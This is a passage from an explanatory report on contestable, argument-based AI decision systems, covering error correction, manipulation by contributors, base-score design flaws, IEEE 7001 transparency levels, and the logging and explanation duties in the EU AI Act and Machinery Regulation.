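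The test covered 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The researchers then corrected the errors they found for a single patient by adjusting the scores for one treatment and clarifying two descriptions that the language model used to extract facts about patients. Across all the patients, the share of recommendations that matched the reference labels rose from 80% to 88%. In one of the errors, the graph contained the right objections to surgery, but the language model had not identified that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. Inspecting the arguments showed that a fact was missing, but not why the model had missed it.

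A bad correction would spread just as widely, so an overseer should rerun old cases before accepting any correction. People may also submit bad corrections on purpose. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) warns that letting people challenge a system also lets them give it misleading evidence, and suggests limiting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. In the smoking example, the robot could accept statements about consent only from A and statements about B's health only from B, and let neither set the weights. This would stop each from claiming a higher weight than the other, though either could still lie. Weighting by trust is riskier because it could bring back the bias towards caregivers that Civit and colleagues warned about.

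A similar conflict of interest can arise within the program. In the implementation described in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the software agent that writes an argument also sets its base score. The paper suggests that a separate model could do the scoring. The implementation's formula also turns base scores from 0 to 1 into strengths from 0.50 to 0.73 when nothing supports or attacks the argument. Someone who contested such an argument by lowering its base score to 0 would probably think they had eliminated it, but it would keep a strength of 0.5.

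### What standards and laws require

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. At level 3, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. Participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study rated this kind of question most important.

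The main binding rules are in EU law:

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems automatically log events |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system can interpret its output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseers can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
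| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year |

None of these provisions requires a robot to choose by stored reasons. A log of events can satisfy Article 12 without containing any considerations for or against an action. Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons, but it covers only systems with sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include the triage of emergency patients, so Article 86 would probably cover BOB but not a robot that keeps household secrets.

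On 29 June 2026, weeks before the EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to take effect, the EU adopted a delay (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, so developers still have little official guidance on what counts as an interpretable output.

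The same amendment removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that this issue nearly derailed the negotiations. The European Parliament argued that such products are already heavily regulated and that a second layer of rules would duplicate costs. Social Europe objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent requirements on, for example, data governance and bias, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add safeguards for AI.

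The Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027, requires some records of decisions made by "self-evolving" systems. It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as one. Even if the forklift's braking system did count, the driver would have no right under the regulation to see the records, because it reserves them for national authorities checking that the machine complies.
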